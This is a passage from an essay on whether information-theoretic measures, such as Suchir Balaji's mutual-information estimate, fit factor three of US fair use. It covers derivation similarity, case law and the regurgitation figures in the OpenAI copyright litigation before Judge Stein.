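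Many of ChatGPT's answers raise the same problem. In his programming example, Balaji asks ChatGPT why 0.1 + 0.2 doesn't equal exactly 0.3 in floating point arithmetic, and compares the answer with one from the forum Stack Overflow. He accepts that the two aren't substantially similar. Both have to explain how computers store decimals, and this shared explanation would add to the mutual information even though nobody owns it.

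Information theory does offer a way to leave such material out. If F stands for the unprotected content of the original, the information that the new work shares with the rest is:

I(X;Y|F) = H(Y|F) − H(Y|X,F)

For the telephone listings this is zero, because someone who already has the names and numbers in alphabetical order learns nothing more from Rural's directory. Balaji's calculation has no such step, and adding one would require a legal judgement about what belongs in F.

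### One work at a time

Balaji's formula gives one total for the whole dataset, and there is no simple way to share it out among the individual works that factor three is about. Suppose that two magazines print the same new poem, which contains 500 bits, and a chatbot trained on both recites it. Each magazine on its own shares 500 bits with the output, but the two together also share only 500:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁) = 500 + 0

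Whichever magazine comes first in the sum gets all the credit. Training another model without one of the magazines wouldn't help, because that model would still learn the poem from the other.

A court would ask who wrote the poem and how much of it the chatbot recited. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) quotes Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's point that copyists cannot defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied the work from somewhere else. This creates a difficulty for any measure that compares what a model learned with what it would have learned from different data.

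### The heart of a book

"Substantiality" also has a qualitative side. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), The Nation magazine had printed about 300 words from the unpublished memoirs of former president Gerald Ford, roughly 0.15% of a manuscript of some 200,000 words. Writing for the Supreme Court majority, Justice O'Connor treated the quoted passages, which included Ford's account of pardoning Richard Nixon, as the heart of the book, and factor three counted against the magazine.

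An equally long passage about Ford's golf would have contained about as many bits. A high RMI is therefore poor evidence that a model took the important parts of a work. The ruling is equally unhelpful to defendants, because copying a tiny percentage of a work can still be substantial.

O'Connor also noted that the quotations made up at least 13% of the magazine's article. She held that a copyist can't excuse copying by pointing to how much else the new work contains, but that relying heavily on copied words is evidence of their value. So the share of the output, which is what Balaji estimated, has a minor place in factor three. But the share in that case consisted of verbatim quotations from one identified book.

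### Measuring what is left after filtering

Others had applied information theory to copyright before Balaji. The law professors Alan Durham and Jeanne Fromer did so in 2004 and 2014, and in 2022 *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, by Scheffler, Tromer and Varia, proposed a measure of substantial similarity that courts could use.

Two years before Balaji's essay, they considered mutual information and rejected it because a court has only the two actual texts. They saw no established precedent for considering works that nobody wrote, even if a court had good evidence of how probable those works were.

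Their alternative measures a text by the shortest computer program that produces it. The two sides in a dispute first agree on what copyright doesn't protect, including the facts and ideas in both works and any relevant background, and both may use this material at no cost. The plaintiff then writes the shortest program she can that produces the disputed text with the help of the original. The defendant writes the shortest one he can that does so without the original's protected parts. Scheffler and colleagues call the difference "derivation similarity":

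derivation similarity = cost without the protected parts − cost with them

A program's score is its length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time. Without the second term, a party could submit a very short program that tried every possible text until it found the right one. The running-time term adds about n bits for a search through 2ⁿ possibilities, so the party gains nothing by submitting such a program.

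Suppose a new book repeats a 1,000-character passage from a novel of 500,000 characters, and both sides may use good compression software without counting its bits. The defendant's program must contain the compressed passage, which takes about 950 bits. The plaintiff's program can copy the passage from the novel, using 19 bits for where it starts, 10 for its length and perhaps 50 for the copy instruction. Ignoring running time, the difference is about 870 bits. If the passage were a list of telephone numbers that both sides had agreed not to count, both programs would be short and the difference would be close to zero.

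This measure has the same form as comparing two models trained with and without a text, but it removes the unprotected material first and deals with one work at a time. Scheffler and colleagues applied it to a series of landmark cases, including *Feist*, and got results consistent with the rulings. But they chose the background material themselves, knowing the rulings, so the agreement is weak evidence that the measure would settle a new dispute.

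The measure also has practical limits. No general method can find the shortest possible program, so the result depends on how short a program each side manages to write. The measure works badly when both programs are long, because small real differences get lost, and it can't be used where one side has relevant trade secrets. It also doesn't account for fair use. Using it for factor three would require dividing by the information in the original. In the example, 870 bits out of about 475,000 is 0.18%, close to the share of Ford's manuscript that The Nation quoted, but a judge would still have to decide whether the passage was the heart of the book.

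Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues raise a broader objection in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023). They mainly criticize two measures of how much a model depends on particular training data. Differential privacy limits how much any single item can change the outcome of training. Near access-freeness, which Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), compares a model with a "safe" one that never had access to a given work. The model may be at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe one to produce any given output, so a smaller k is stricter.

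Elkin-Koren and colleagues reply that copyright law doesn't treat influence as a harm. It encourages authors to build on earlier ideas and facts, and allows brief quotation and parody. In one case they cite, a court let a film studio reuse the plot of a play in which a Jewish father and an Irish father quarrel, their children marry, and the two men reconcile after grandchildren are born. The court's reason was that a plot that general is only an idea. A measure of influence would count all of these permitted uses against a model.

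Such a measure can also miss infringement. A model that never had access to Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince could still pick up her protected expression from Andy Warhol's portraits, which were based on it. The first problem applies fully to RMI, but this second one affects RMI less than it affects tests that remove one work from the training data, because Balaji's X would include the portraits too.

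Elkin-Koren and colleagues dismiss Scheffler and colleagues in one sentence for overlooking the difference between ideas and expression. That seems unfair, since the agreed background is meant to exclude ideas. A fairer criticism is that the framework leaves the hardest part to the court. Cohen does the same in his own work, treating "ideas" and "substantial similarity" as inputs for the law to supply. He agrees that copyright can't be reduced to privacy, but considers the argument a straw man because mathematical guarantees needn't attempt such a reduction.

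Elkin-Koren and colleagues suggest measuring how unusual an element of a work is among existing works, as evidence of its originality. A judge would consider this number but still make the decision.

### What reaches the public

The leading precedent for the output reading of factor three is *Authors Guild v. Google*, the 2015 Google Books case. Google had scanned millions of entire books and showed searchers short snippets. In a passage that OpenAI (2026) quotes in its brief of 4 September, the appeals court said that how much Google copied mattered less than how much it made accessible to a public for whom this might be a "competing substitute". The plaintiffs could piece together up to 16% of a book from snippets, but the court still found fair use, partly because Google had built in restrictions.

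Balaji mentions this decision's discussion of factor one but not its approach to factor three. Under that approach, bits would matter only if people could use them in place of the original. Information "mixed in throughout the sample" could be present in every answer without letting anyone read the book.

In two Californian rulings on language models from 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judges found that training on books was highly transformative, meaning that its purpose was very different from that of the books. According to the passages OpenAI quotes on factor three, both judges accepted the use of entire books as reasonably necessary for that purpose. On this reasoning, the permitted amount depends on the purpose, and there is no fixed limit in bits. The judge in *Kadrey* also noted, under factor one, that experts could get Meta's models to reproduce no more than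 50 words of the plaintiffs' books.

In a brief supporting the authors, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that Google Books is a different kind of case and that OpenAI is wrong to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The Google Books ruling carries more weight in the OpenAI litigation than those two rulings because it came from the appeals court whose decisions bind federal judges in New York.

### The numbers in the OpenAI litigation

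About a dozen suits against OpenAI, including those of the Authors Guild and The New York Times, are now before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September the parties asked him to rule on fair use without a trial (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

The plaintiffs spend less than a page on factor three in *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026). They argue that OpenAI copied their books in full and had no need to, since it could have built a general-purpose model without the books. Elsewhere in the motion, they say that training encodes a work's expressive elements, such as its sentence structure and the choice and order of its words. This is close to Balaji's idea of a novel as a long series of choices, but they don't quantify it in their argument on factor three.

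OpenAI's brief reports that its expert searched 95 million outputs, drawn from 20 million ChatGPT conversations, for text from 212 books and found 14 cases of verbatim or nearly verbatim regurgitation. Twelve were 32 words or shorter, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. OpenAI says the authors' own review of a larger, overlapping sample found 31 cases in 108 million conversations.

The authors' expert also tried to get the models to reproduce text from the books, mostly by giving them passages and telling them to continue. OpenAI says he succeeded in 0.53% of more than 5.3 million attempts. The longest passage he extracted was 1,899 words of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*.

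| Figure | What it counts | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| 73% to 94% (Balaji) | Information estimated to come from the training data | The information in a few ChatGPT answers |
| 0.00007% (OpenAI) | Cases of regurgitation from 212 books | 20 million conversations |
| At most 0.017% (OpenAI) | Words regurgitated in any one of those cases | The words in the book concerned |
| 0.62% (OpenAI) | Words in the longest passage extracted | The words in *A Game of Thrones* |

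Balaji's range and OpenAI's figures can both be correct because they measure different things. ChatGPT's explanation of floating point arithmetic could draw nearly all of its information from the training data without repeating any sentence from it. Balaji's method would then give the explanation a high score, while OpenAI's expert would count no copying. Neither result would show how much protected expression the explanation contains.

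The 0.00007% figure isn't a portion of any work, so it fits the wording of factor three no better than Balaji's does. Most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with these books, so the rate would fall if people asked for twice as many recipes, even if the models treated novels the same way. The figure is better evidence of how rarely users come across such text, though a billion conversations at the same rate would contain about 700 cases. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filters their output, so the figure can't show how much of the books the models have memorized.

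The 0.62% figure does measure a portion of one work. It is about four times the share that counted against The Nation, and the passage is about six times as long as The Nation's excerpts. The cases still differ, because The Nation published its excerpts ahead of an unreleased book, whereas the authors' expert needed millions of prompts, and OpenAI points out that anyone can read the same passage in the book's free Kindle sample. But under *Harper & Row*, OpenAI needs these facts about access and substitution, because the percentage alone wouldn't be enough.

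The authors filed their motion a day after OpenAI's, and it isn't a reply to these figures. In one section, they argue that the models reproduce their text for users, but the lawyers removed almost all of the evidence from the public version. OpenAI states that the authors admit ChatGPT doesn't provide even excerpts of their books. The two sides seem to disagree about both what the authors have conceded and what that concession means.

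Siding with OpenAI, the US Department of Justice told the court in a statement of 1 September that training language models on copyrighted works is fair use, and that the law should treat training separately from any infringing outputs (Sag 2026, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*). If Stein accepts that separation, Balaji's approach will have little role, because it uses the outputs as evidence of how much the training took from the works.

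In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) argues that courts should judge outputs under realistic conditions, and objects to "vague assertions" that models absorb the expressive value of their training data. RMI is an attempt to make such assertions precise, but it doesn't yet answer Sag's objection because the information it counts need not be expressive.

Neither side cites Balaji or uses entropy in its argument on factor three in training. The Associated Press reported that earlier in the litigation, in November 2024, the month he died, lawyers for the Times named him in a court filing as someone who might have relevant documents. Such documents could be evidence of what OpenAI did even if his mathematics was wrong. Hendrix reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals on 6 November 2026 and had not ruled on fair use as of 11 November.
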